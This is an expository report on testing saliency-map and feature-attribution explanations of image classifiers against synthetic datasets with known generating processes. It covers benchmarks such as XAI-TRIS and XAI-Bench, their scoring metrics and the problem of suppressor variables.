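# Testing explanations of image classifiers on synthetic data with a known generating process, and why real photographs resist the method

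## What does it mean to check an explanation against the truth?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the adjustable numbers in this arithmetic, called weights. The network computes a score for each possible label and returns the one with the highest score. Anyone with access to the weights can read them, but cannot tell from them why the network labelled a particular photograph "dog". The field of explainable AI tries to supply the reason.

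An image classifier labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn "dog", and an explanation program overlays a heat map that is brightest on the dog's left ear. The classifier may have used the ear, or it may have used the lawn, because many dogs in its training photographs stood on grass. In that second case, the program may have marked the ear only because ears have sharp outlines. The heat map looks the same either way, and nobody has a record of the true reason to check it against.

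In this report, an explanation is any output meant to show why a trained network gave a particular answer or what a part of the network represents. The most common kind is the feature attribution, which gives each input feature (here, each pixel) a number for its importance to the answer. A feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map, is called a saliency map.

### Where the maps come from

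Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model. If the score for a class is $S(x) = w^\top x + b$, where $x$ lists the pixel values, then the size of $w_i$ is the importance of pixel $i$. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near any given image it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives $\partial S/\partial x_i$. The gradient map shows the size of these derivatives, so it is brightest where a small change to a pixel would change the score most.

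Six other methods turn up again and again in the tests:

- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a neutral "baseline" image $x'$, usually black, to the photograph: $(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$.
- LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the score backwards through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the units that contributed until it reaches the pixels.
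- Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues described in *Grad-CAM* (2016), uses the gradients that flow into the last convolutional layer, where the network still keeps a rough spatial grid, to draw a coarse map of important regions.
- LIME switches patches of the image on and off, records the scores, and fits a small linear model to them whose weights become the map.
- SHAP approximates the Shapley value from game theory, a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the features.
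- RISE covers the image with many random masks and rates each pixel by the scores the network gives when that pixel stays visible.

These methods compute different quantities, so their maps often differ, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, counted 32 explanation methods in the studies they reviewed, with no consensus on how best to evaluate them. Methods can disagree even on a function as simple as $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat at 2, so the gradient attribution for $x$ is 0, while the Integrated Gradients attribution is 1.

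Sundararajan and colleagues give a second example, $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, while the Shapley calculation assigns half to each input. They concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective. So even when we know a function completely, there may be no single right way to split the credit. But an input $x_3$ that doesn't appear in the formula deserves none, and most tests against a known truth rely on facts of this kind.

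### The usual checks

The easiest check is to look at the map and judge whether it makes sense, but this favors plausible maps whether or not they are accurate. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared several saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without a network or training data. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. A viewer can find an outline of a dog convincing even if it doesn't show what the network used to classify the photograph. Some researchers make the check less subjective by drawing a box around the object and measuring how much of the attribution falls inside, but this assumes that the network ought to have used the object. If the network relied on the lawn around the dog instead, an accurate map would score poorly.

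Other checks test the explanation against the network itself. If the ear matters, covering it should lower the score for "dog". The deletion test removes pixels in order of their brightness on the map, brightest first, and records how fast the score falls. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order. Both aim to measure faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the network uses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, requires the map to mark every region that substantially influences the output and no other region.

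A pixel always has some value, so the tester can only "remove" it by replacing it with something else, such as black, the average colour or noise. An image of a dog with a black patch in place of its ear is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the images the network was trained on. The score may therefore fall because the image is strange rather than because the ear is missing.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on a standard photograph classifier with over 15 attribution methods and more than 2,000 images, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the value used to fill in deleted pixels. They then proved that the same thing happens in a linear model. Setting pixel $i$ to zero changes the score by $w_i x_i$, which puts Integrated Gradients and RISE among the best possible methods. Adding uniform noise instead changes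 the score by an amount that depends on $w_i$ and the noise, which puts the plain gradient among the best. The insertion test gave steadier rankings, but for a poor reason. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score builds up while the image is still far out of distribution.

Hooker and colleagues tried to get around this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the top-ranked pixels from the images, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures the loss of accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a loss of accuracy should mean a loss of information. But the explanation was about the original network, and a new one trained on images without ears can learn to recognise snouts instead. In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations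 and How to Tackle It*, Rahnama (2023) questions how useful the result is if the retrained network no longer represents the original.

A network trained on images with dog-shaped holes can also learn to identify a dog from the shape of the hole. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits a later test, ROAD, with pointing this out and with filling the gaps by estimation instead of retraining. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) nevertheless reports a persistent bias in both ROAR and ROAD connected with how blurry a map is.

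Even if the fill-in problem were solved, the tests would still measure different things. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare two common criteria. Sufficiency measures whether the highlighted features alone keep the score up, and comprehensiveness measures whether the score falls without them. Suppose a network gives a high dog score to any image with either a dog's ear or its snout. An explanation that highlights only the ear does well on sufficiency, because the ear is enough, and badly on comprehensiveness, because the snout remains. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two criteria, and a third that compares predicted with observed changes in the score, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. All three depend only on the network's output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness*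 (2025) points out that an altered image may get the same score as the original through different internal computations.

The last common check changes the network instead of the picture. Adebayo and colleagues took a trained photograph classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers, starting from the top layer and redrawing the maps at each stage. By the end nothing of the training remains, so a map that depended on what the network had learned should look different. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, gave almost the same map throughout. With Integrated Gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several stages, although the rank correlation between the original and new signed maps had dropped to zero almost at once.

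Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a method may fail this test because of the choice of task. If a picture contains one centred object, the map for an untrained network may highlight that object, and so may the correct map for a trained one. The similarity between the maps then doesn't show whether the method works. So they built a task with two objects per image, such as an espresso and a baboon, where the label depended on only one of them. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed before, passed on this task because it highlighted both halves of the image for an untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one.

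Passing does not prove much either. A program that turned the weights into an arbitrary scatter of dots would give a new map for every new set of weights but explain nothing. Yona and Greenfeld think the condition may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods. They could say which map was correct only because they had designed the task so that high accuracy required the network to use one object and ignore the other.

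Without that kind of knowledge, it is hard to tell what caused a bad result. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that every empirical check they could think of failed to separate artefacts of the altered picture, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. Rahnama calls this the blame problem.

### Building the answer in

One remedy is to make the pictures oneself. A known generative model is a fully specified process that turns named factors and random noise into an image and a label. A factor is a named cause that the experimenter can set independently, such as shape, position or lighting. As a diagram in words:

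> factors + noise → drawing program → image
>
> factors → labelling rule → label

In symbols, the image is $x = g(z, \varepsilon)$ and its label is $y = h(z)$. For the dog, $z$ might hold ear shape, coat colour, pose and light, and $\varepsilon$ the random speckle of the fur and the lawn. The rule $h$ might assign breed A to dogs with pointed ears and breed B to dogs with floppy ears. The network trains only on images and labels, while the experimenter also has $z$, $g$ and $h$.

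This gives the experimenter a known answer. As long as the other factors vary independently of the ears, the label can be predicted from the ears but not from the lawn. Researchers can then score how well an explanation map matches the ear's pixels, using formulas that differ between test sets.

It also makes interventions possible. An intervention changes one factor or part while holding the rest fixed, to see how the output changes. The drawing program can produce the same dog, in the same pose and light and with the same speckle, with floppy ears in place of pointed ones, and with the right piece of lawn showing behind them. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, contrast this with natural data, where taking a feature away usually means guessing what to put there. (A caveat: a dog with no ears at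 all is still a strange picture, however well drawn, unless the training set contains some.)

The experimenter can generate unlimited images, so sampling error need not be a problem. The experimenter can also control the difficulty, by shrinking the ears, cluttering the lawn or adding a second clue to the breed, and see when a method fails.

Statisticians have long tested their estimators on simulated data. They choose the coefficients, generate observations from them, and check whether the estimator recovers the coefficients. Explanation researchers have done the same with tables of numbers. One dataset that Rahnama describes has ten random inputs, and the probability of the label depends only on the product of the first two, so a correct explanation should assign no importance to the other eight.

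### Data truth and model truth

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced two small image datasets that are among the early examples, although its main aim was to control what a network learns. One of them, Toy Color, consists of 5×5 images in which each pixel has one of four colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels share a colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ in colour from one another. In class 2, neither rule holds. Either rule alone is enough to label every image correctly.

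A map can be checked against the data truth or the model truth. The data truth is which features the data-generating process ties to the label, here seven pixels (the four corners and three in the top row). The model truth is which features the trained network uses, so it depends on the network. Ross and colleagues found that both gradient maps and LIME picked out the corners each time they retrained the network from a new random start. If the maps are right, a map of the corners alone fully accounts for what the network uses but leaves out three of the seven pixels tied to the label.

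This is somewhat circular, because the evidence about the network comes from the maps whose quality is in question. A further experiment by Ross and colleagues helps. When they penalised large gradients at the corners during training, the network switched to the top-row rule. When they also penalised large gradients in the top row, its accuracy was no better than guessing, though they warn that this figure may be misleading because the penalty needed was so strong.

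Accuracy on their other dataset, Decoy MNIST, gives evidence of what the network used without relying on any map. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues added a small grey patch to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the digit determined the shade of the patch ($255 - 25y$ for digit $y$), and in the test images the shade was random. Their network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% in testing on ordinary MNIST, but 99.6% and 55% on the decoy version. The network must have been using the patch. It must also have been using the digit, because guessing among ten digits would give only about 10%.

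Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' review of such image sets lists the shape of the digit as the true explanation for Decoy MNIST. But this network also uses the patch, so a faithful map would have to highlight the patch too. A tester who counted that as an error would be blaming the map for something the network did. Rahnama raises this objection to ground truth taken from synthetic data.

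## How is an image set with a known mechanism built, and how are explanations scored on it?

Ross and colleagues' Toy Color images have 25 pixels each, enough to hold a labelling rule but too few to resemble the images modern classifiers handle. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) keeps the rule simple but uses larger greyscale images of 64×64 pixels. In most of them, the network has to tell a T from an L on a noisy background. The shapes are tetrominoes, the four-block pieces in Tetris. The 12 datasets, one for each combination of four tasks and three backgrounds, contain 40,000 images each.

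### Drawing one image

Start with a blank grid and set the pixels of a T to 1. Each of its four blocks is 8 pixels wide and 8 high, so the T covers 256 of the 4,096 pixels. A Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, then softens the outline a little. For the background, draw an independent random number for every pixel. The image is a weighted sum of the two:

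$$x = \alpha\,R(Ha) + (1-\alpha)\,G\eta$$

Here $a$ is the shape, $H$ the softening filter, $R$ an optional shift and rotation, $\eta$ the noise and $G$ an optional blur of the noise. Before mixing, Clark and colleagues divide the shapes and the backgrounds each by their overall magnitude across the dataset, so that $\alpha$ sets the balance between them, from only background at $\alpha = 0$ to only shape at $\alpha = 1$. In the notation of the previous section, the shape and its placement are the factors $z$, and the noise is $\varepsilon$.

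For the easiest task on plain noise, $\alpha$ is 0.03. The shape therefore brightens its pixels by only about an eighth of the noise's standard deviation, and a person looking at the image would see static. A network can still succeed by adding up weak evidence from hundreds of pixels. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error for a given generating process, would label about 92% of these images correctly. We can calculate this limit from the equation, but not for a set of dog photographs, whose generating process is unknown.

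A second recipe multiplies instead of adding:

$$x = (1 - \alpha\,R(Ha)) \cdot G\eta$$

Now the shape is a region where the noise is weaker. Pixels still average zero everywhere, and only their spread is smaller inside the shape. A model that just adds up weighted pixel values can't use that difference.

### Four tasks and three backgrounds

- In the linear task (LIN), a T near the top left means class 0 and an L near the bottom right means class 1. The recipe is the additive one.
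- The multiplicative task (MULT) has the same shapes in the same places, with the multiplicative recipe.
- In the moved and rotated task (RIGID), the T or L can appear anywhere, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees. The blocks are 4 pixels wide here, to leave more room for movement.
- In the XOR task, both shapes appear in every image, and each one either brightens or darkens its pixels. If both brighten or both darken, the class is 0. If one brightens and the other darkens, the class is 1.

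Any method that looks at one pixel at a time fails under XOR. In each class, a pixel inside the T is brighter than the background in half the images and darker in the other half, so knowing its value leaves the odds at 50–50. Knowing the whole T doesn't help either, because the label depends on whether the T and the L have the same sign. Ranking pixels by their correlation with the label would find nothing, even with unlimited data. A linear model fails too, because the average image is the same in both classes.

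The first background is white noise, in which every pixel is independent of the others. The second is the same noise after a heavy blur (a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 10 pixels), which makes nearby pixels correlated. For the third, Clark and colleagues took crops from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then converted them to greyscale and shifted them to an average of zero.

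In the ImageNet version, only the shape and the labelling rule come from a known mechanism, because nobody has written down the process that made the photographs. It is therefore a planted-feature test, in which a researcher adds a feature to real images and ties it to the label.

### Which pixels count as important

The set of truly important pixels, $F^+$, contains every pixel where the softened shape is not zero:

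$$F^+(x) = \{\,d : (R(Ha))_d \neq 0\,\}$$

In theory a Gaussian filter spreads each shape over the whole image, so Clark and colleagues cut the smoothing off at 5% of its maximum. Each image in the LIN and MULT tasks contains only one of the two shapes, but they count the positions of both as important, because an empty top-left corner is as informative to the network as an L at the bottom right.

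In LIN, MULT and XOR, the two shapes cover 512 pixels, an eighth of the image. Softening adds a rim, which brings $F^+$ to about a fifth of the image. In RIGID, the single shape covers 64 pixels, and $F^+$, including the rim, is under 5% of the image.

This set is based on the rule that a feature is important only if it is statistically associated with the label or the designer tied it to the label by construction. The second condition is needed because no single pixel in the XOR task is associated with the label, so a rule based only on single-pixel associations would leave that task's $F^+$ empty.

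### Three scores

Clark and colleagues take the absolute value of the feature attribution $s$ at each pixel, so negative attributions count as much as positive ones of the same size. They then compare the resulting map with $F^+$ in three ways.

Precision is the fraction of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels that belong to $F^+$, where $k$ is the size of $F^+$. The order of the pixels ranked below the top $k$ does not affect it.

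Importance mass accuracy (IMA) is the share of all the importance in the map that falls on $F^+$:

$$\mathrm{IMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F^+} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

The earth mover's distance treats the map as piles of earth and asks how much work it takes to move them into an even layer over $F^+$. Work is the amount moved times the distance in pixels. If $\mathrm{OT}$ is the least possible work for one unit of earth, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the distance between opposite corners of the image, then the score is

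$$\mathrm{EMD} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{OT}(s, F^+)}{\delta_{\max}}$$

All three scores have a maximum of 1. For example, suppose the signal in a 4×4 image is the 2×2 square at the top left. If 6 of a map's 10 units of importance fall on the signal, its IMA is 0.6. If the units are spread evenly over all 16 pixels, its IMA is 4/16, or 0.25.

| Where the 10 units go | Precision | IMA | EMD score |
|---|---|---|---|
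| 1.5 on each signal pixel, 4 on a pixel beside the square | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 on each signal pixel, 4 on the bottom-right corner | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| All 10 on one signal pixel | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Spread evenly over all 16 pixels | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

(Where pixels tie, the precision is the average over random ways of breaking the tie.)

The first two maps differ only in where the stray importance sits, and only the EMD score reflects that difference. EMD is also the score that least separates weak maps from uninformative ones. The even map, which carries no information, gets 0.63, and the map with 60% of its importance in the right place scores only slightly higher. An EMD score of 0.7 therefore means little without the score of an uninformative map on the same image.

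The map with all its attribution on one pixel is included because a network may use only some of the important pixels, $F^+$. Clark and colleagues accept this possibility and say that a map showing only the pixels used should count as equally correct. IMA gives such a map full marks, while precision and the EMD score do not. However, IMA also gives full marks to a map that shows one pixel when the network used four.

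### Making sure the network has learned the task

If a network has not learned to tell a T from an L, there is no reason to expect its explanation to highlight either shape. Clark and colleagues therefore require an average test accuracy of at least 80% over ten trained models, and they tried 20 values of $\alpha$ for each dataset to find one that met this requirement. They scored explanations only on test images that every suitable network had labelled correctly.

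They used three kinds of network. The simplest, used only in the LIN task, is a linear model with a single layer. The second, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), has four layers in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. The third is a small convolutional network (CNN), which slides the same filters across the whole image. The table gives the chosen $\alpha$ and the range of average accuracies across the networks.

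| Task | White noise | Smoothed noise | ImageNet crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | α = 0.03; 87.9–90.1% | α = 0.02; 99.9–100% | α = 0.1; 86.2–93.9% |
| MULT | α = 0.64; 85.8–100% | α = 0.04; 89.2–98.5% | α = 0.3; 91.2–91.3% |
| RIGID | α = 0.575; 88.9–100% | α = 0.375; 99.5–100% | α = 0.6; 92.0–99.9% |
| XOR | α = 0.1; 99.9–100% | α = 0.1; 100% | α = 0.2; 99.9–100% |

On white noise, the networks in the LIN task come close to the 92% ceiling, so they must be using most of the available evidence. Passing the 80% threshold alone would not guarantee this, because a classifier that only checked for a T in the top-left corner, and did not use the L, could reach about 84% on the same images.

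The RIGID task needs a far stronger signal. At $\alpha = 0.575$, the shape is roughly ten times as strong as the white noise and plainly visible, but the MLP reaches only 88.9% accuracy, while the CNN classifies every image correctly. A CNN can reuse one detector at every position, which an MLP has no built-in way to do.

### Baselines that ignore the network

The worked example showed why a raw score needs something to stand next to. Clark and colleagues supply four maps that anyone could draw without having the network at all:

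- the output of a Sobel filter, which measures how steeply brightness changes;
- the output of a Laplace filter, which measures how sharply that slope itself changes;
- random values;
- the image itself, rectified so that no value is negative.

The lowest baseline is a map of random values, whose IMA on average equals the share of pixels in $F^+$, about a fifth in three of the tasks and only a few per cent in RIGID. The two edge filters are a harder baseline to beat because, as Adebayo and colleagues had noted earlier, a map can look right just by tracing outlines. On a blurred background, the outline of a strong enough shape is the sharpest edge in the picture, so a filter will find it whatever the network does.

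### What the benchmark found

Clark and colleagues tested sixteen explanation methods, including LIME, LRP, Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP. They report that popular methods often failed to do significantly better than the random maps and the edge filters. These methods assigned importance to background pixels that have no statistical relationship with the label. The paper shows the scores as box plots over many images, so each method has a distribution of scores that overlaps with others, not a single figure.

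This is a poor result for the methods, because they had access to the trained network and the filters did not. It also means that a high score on this benchmark doesn't by itself show that a map reflects the network. A method has to beat the filters before its score counts as evidence of anything beyond the picture.

Every family of methods has some weaknesses. In earlier tests by the same group on linear data, methods based on activation patterns performed better than others. These methods measure how each pixel varies with the model's output instead of how the model weights it. PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend this idea to deep networks. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) report in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that both showed weaknesses on the non-linear tasks of XAI-TRIS.

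Explanations for different architectures could also be "vastly different", even though the networks solved the same task on the same images. In the XOR task, the MLP and the CNN both label at least 99.9% of the images correctly, so accuracy can't account for much of any difference between their explanations. A score against $F^+$ can't show whether the networks learned to combine the same pixels differently, in which case the maps should differ, or whether the explanation methods react to the architecture itself.

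The background has a clearer effect. At $\alpha = 0.02$ on white noise, the best possible classifier for the LIN task would be right only about 82% of the time. On smoothed noise with the same $\alpha$, all three networks reach at least 99.9% accuracy. Smoothing gives pixels inside the shape nearly the same noise as their neighbours just outside, so a network can subtract one from the other to uncover the signal. The outside pixels are suppressor variables, features with no link to the label that still improve the prediction. Explanation methods tend to highlight these pixels, which lowers the methods' scores against $F^+$.

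Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested this account by removing the correlation. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes all features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. They applied five whitening techniques to an 8×8 version of the smoothed images, trained new networks on the results, and explained those networks with sixteen methods. On average, precision was lower on smoothed noise than on white noise, and the three best techniques recovered most of that loss. The other two helped less. One of them, Cholesky whitening, works through the pixels in order and leaves the top-left pixel unchanged, so its result depends on which pixel comes first.

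That is good evidence that correlated backgrounds cause much of the drop. It is weaker evidence that whitening is a remedy, because the improvement varied a lot between methods and networks, and the explanation after whitening is of a different network. The differences among the best techniques also call for caution, because two of them, sphering and symmetric orthogonalization, should be the same operation on the experiment's centred data, by the paper's definitions. Yet the paper describes the maps after symmetric orthogonalization as the most concentrated. Variation between training runs, or some detail of the code, is a likely reason.

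Gjølbye and colleagues changed the explanation instead of the images. Their method, PatternLocal, starts from the local linear weights $w$ that LIME or a similar method produces around one image. It then measures how each feature covaries with the linear model's output, $w^\top x$, across similar training images. A feature that only helps to cancel noise therefore tends to drop out of the explanation. PatternLocal consistently outperformed the other methods they tested on XAI-TRIS.

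That result should probably be discounted a little, because every method's settings were tuned on a separate part of the same benchmark, where the important pixels are known. They aren't known for real photographs, so the methods can't be tuned this way there. PatternLocal also needs representative training data, with enough images similar to the one it explains, while LIME can work from the network and a single picture.

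### What a fully known distribution adds

Besides marking the right pixels, a known mechanism can supply exact probabilities, which make it possible to calculate some explanations. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduces XAI-Bench, a library built on this idea. It uses tables of numbers rather than images, but the same principle applies to images.

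Many explanation methods estimate what a model would output if only some of the features were known. The natural way to do this is to average the output over the missing features, given the values of the known ones. On real data this average can only be guessed, often badly, because few or no examples in the dataset share the particular combination of known values. If the features come from a normal distribution that the researcher chose, a formula gives the distribution of the missing features. For two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, once $x_2$ is known, $x_1$ has mean $\rho x_2$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$.

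These averages give exact Shapley values, which SHAP only approximates. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1$, the correlation is 0.5, and both features equal 1 in the case being explained. The expected output is 0 when neither feature is known, 0.5 when only $x_2$ is known, and 1 whenever $x_1$ is known. If $x_1$ is revealed first, it gets a credit of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0, and if $x_2$ is revealed first, each gets 0.5. Averaging the two orders gives 0.75 to $x_1$ and 0.25 to $x_2$.

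So a feature that does not appear in the model receives a quarter of the credit, which conflicts with the principle that an unused input deserves none. Liu and colleagues therefore also implement a version that treats the missing features as independent of the known ones, which here gives credits of 1 and 0. Exact calculation removes the estimation error, but users must still choose between the two definitions. Liu and colleagues recommend this "interventional" version to someone who wants to be true to the model, for instance to explain a loan rejection. The "observational" version, which uses the real correlations, suits someone who wants to be true to the data.

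Unlike $F^+$, these values come from the trained model and the data distribution, so using them does not require assuming that the model learned the intended rule.

Because the exact values were known, Liu and colleagues could measure how well each method's output correlated with them. They trained a neural network on features with a correlation of 0.5 and used the observational definition. SHAP scored 0.81, LIME scored 0.71, and SHAPR, a version of SHAP designed for dependent features, scored 0.93. Random weights scored about 0. SHAPR's lead is not very surprising, because it approximates the same values it is scored against.

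Other scores ordered the methods differently. BreakDown had the worst correlation with the exact Shapley values, at −0.13, but the best monotonicity. Monotonicity measures whether the model's output changes by growing steps as features are added in the order the explanation gives. BreakDown scored 0.562 and random weights scored 0.525, so this measure barely separates even the best method from chance. As the correlation between features rose towards 0.99, LIME's score on a faithfulness measure based on removing features also fell, by as much as 90%.

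The library can also generate data that imitates a real table. For a dataset of wine ratings with 11 measured properties, Liu and colleagues computed the correlations among the properties and drew artificial wines from a normal distribution with the same correlations. They then gave each artificial wine a rating based on the real wines most like it. The distributions of the artificial properties differed from the real ones by 0.20 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (maximally different). Liu and colleagues concede that such data almost certainly still differs from real data.

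Computing exact Shapley values for single pixels of an XAI-TRIS image is infeasible even though the distribution is known, because the calculation needs an average for every possible subset of the features. Eleven properties have 2,048 subsets, while the image's 4,096 pixels have $2^{4096}$, a number with more than 1,200 digits. One could instead group the pixels into a few large patches and calculate values for those.

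### A shared platform

Results from separate benchmarks are hard to compare because each team picks its own methods and usually doesn't add new ones later. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype website meant to fix this. A researcher picks a "challenge" (a dataset and a trained network), downloads it with a code template, tests an explanation method locally, and then uploads the code. The platform runs the code in an isolated container on private test images, computes precision, IMA and the EMD score, and adds the result to a public leaderboard.

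Supplying the trained network prevents methods from scoring differently just because one used a more accurate network, which can yield better explanations. Keeping the test images private makes it harder to write a method that simply draws the right answer, but this is still possible because the training data show where the shapes sit in three of the four tasks.

At the time of the paper, the developers had tested the prototype only on XAI-TRIS. They planned to add a linear dataset with a deliberately distracting pattern and a set of brain scans with artificial lesions, followed later by text and tabular data. The Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, Germany's national institute for measurement standards, was to host the site. No new version of EXACT appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026, although work on the XAI-TRIS images has continued.

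## Is it an error to highlight a feature that has no link to the label?

On smoothed backgrounds, XAI-TRIS gives a saliency map a lower score for highlighting pixels just outside the shape, even though a network can use those pixels to cancel noise. The same problem can arise with the dog photographs. Suppose breed A has a pale coat, breed B has a dark one, and the light varies between photographs. The brightness of a coat pixel then depends on both the breed and the light, whereas the brightness of a lawn pixel depends only on the light and so has no link to the breed. A network can still subtract the lawn's brightness from the coat's to correct for the light. If a saliency map highlights the lawn, is that an error in the explanation?

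### Two numbers instead of a picture

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, raised this problem for brain researchers, who often train a linear model on brain recordings and read its weights as a map of the relevant activity. The example needs only two features. Let $z$ be the label, either $+1$ or $-1$, and let $\eta$ be noise:

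$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

In the dog photographs, $x_1$ is the coat pixel, $x_2$ is the lawn pixel and $\eta$ is the light. A model given only $x_2$ can do no better than guess, and one given only $x_1$ makes mistakes whenever the noise outweighs the signal. But $x_1 - x_2 = z$, so a linear model with weights $(1, -1)$ recovers the label perfectly. Someone who judged importance by the size of the weights would conclude that the two features matter equally.

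Here $x_2$ is a suppressor variable. The literature on suppressor variables goes back to a 1941 study of how to predict outcomes such as success in school and marriage.

Noise is rarely shared as exactly as this. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, gave each feature its own normally distributed noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best guess at the noise in $x_1$, given $x_2$, is $(c s_1/s_2)\,x_2$. Subtracting it leaves

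$$x_1 - \frac{c s_1}{s_2}\,x_2$$

The noise that remains is independent of $x_2$, so $x_2$ has nothing more to offer, and the sign of this difference is the Bayes-optimal answer. Rescaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 gives

$$w_1 = a, \qquad w_2 = -\,a\,\frac{c s_1}{s_2}, \qquad a = \left(1 + \left(\frac{c s_1}{s_2}\right)^2\right)^{-1/2}$$

Take $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$. Then $c s_1/s_2$ is about 1.012, which makes $w_1 = 0.703$ and $w_2 = -0.711$. The weight on $x_2$, the feature with no link to the label, is slightly larger in magnitude. If the noise in $x_1$ had three times the standard deviation of the noise in $x_2$, at the same correlation, the weight on $x_2$ would be 2.4 times the size of the weight on $x_1$.

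Using both features instead of $x_1$ alone raises the classifier's accuracy from 86.8% to 96.9%, which eliminates about three-quarters of its errors. The signal has size 1 in both cases, but adding the second feature reduces the noise variance to $s_1^2(1 - c^2) = 0.288$, which lowers the standard deviation from 0.894 to 0.537.

### What the explanation methods give the second feature

Wilming and colleagues used algebra to derive the explanations that a range of methods would give for this classifier. In the table, I apply their formulas to the numbers above. Two of the rows contain explanations of a single case, for which I take $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$.

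| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.703 | −0.711 |
| Pixel flipping | 1.022 | 0.253 |
| Permutation importance | 1.912 | 0.506 |
| Shapley value, interventional, at (2, 1) | 1.406 | −0.711 |
| Shapley value, observational, at (2, 1) | 0.822 | −0.128 |
| Activation pattern | 0.905 | 0 |

The gradient of a linear model is just its weights. Pixel flipping is a form of the deletion test. The simplest version sets a feature's weight to zero and records how much the squared error grows. Deleting $x_2$ this way raises the error from 0.23 to 0.48. Permutation importance instead shuffles a feature's values among the cases. Shuffling $x_2$ increases the error by twice as much as deleting it, because the model fails to remove the noise in each case and also subtracts noise that belongs to another case.

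On a linear model, the interventional Shapley value and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both multiply each weight by the feature's value. The observational Shapley value also gives $x_2$ nonzero credit. Learning $x_2$ alone leaves the expected output at 0, but learning it after $x_1$ changes the expectation, so the average over the two orders is not zero. This credit also depends on $x_1$. At $x_1 = 2$, $x_2$ gets a credit of 0.228 even when its own value is 0.

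Counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision, also involve $x_2$. From the point (2, 1), the shortest route to the decision boundary lowers $x_1$ by 0.49 and raises $x_2$ by 0.49. In the dog example, this means darkening the coat and brightening the lawn, even though the lawn's brightness has no effect on the dog's breed.

### Why the activation pattern gives zero

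The weights describe how to extract the signal from the features. Haufe and colleagues proposed to report the reverse relation, how each feature varies with the extracted signal. They called the result an activation pattern. To compute it, multiply the covariance matrix of the features by the weights, $\mathrm{Cov}(x)\,w$, which gives each feature's covariance with the model's output. For the second feature,

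$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_2, w^\top x) = w_1\,c s_1 s_2 + w_2\,s_2^2 = a\,c s_1 s_2 - a\,c s_1 s_2 = 0$$

The two terms cancel for any correlation. The best classifier has already removed everything that $x_2$ could predict about the noise, so its output no longer varies with $x_2$. For the first feature the pattern is $a(1 + s_1^2(1 - c^2))$, or 0.905. (The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for $x_1$ leaves out the variance of the signal itself and would give 0.20, but $x_2$ gets zero either way.)

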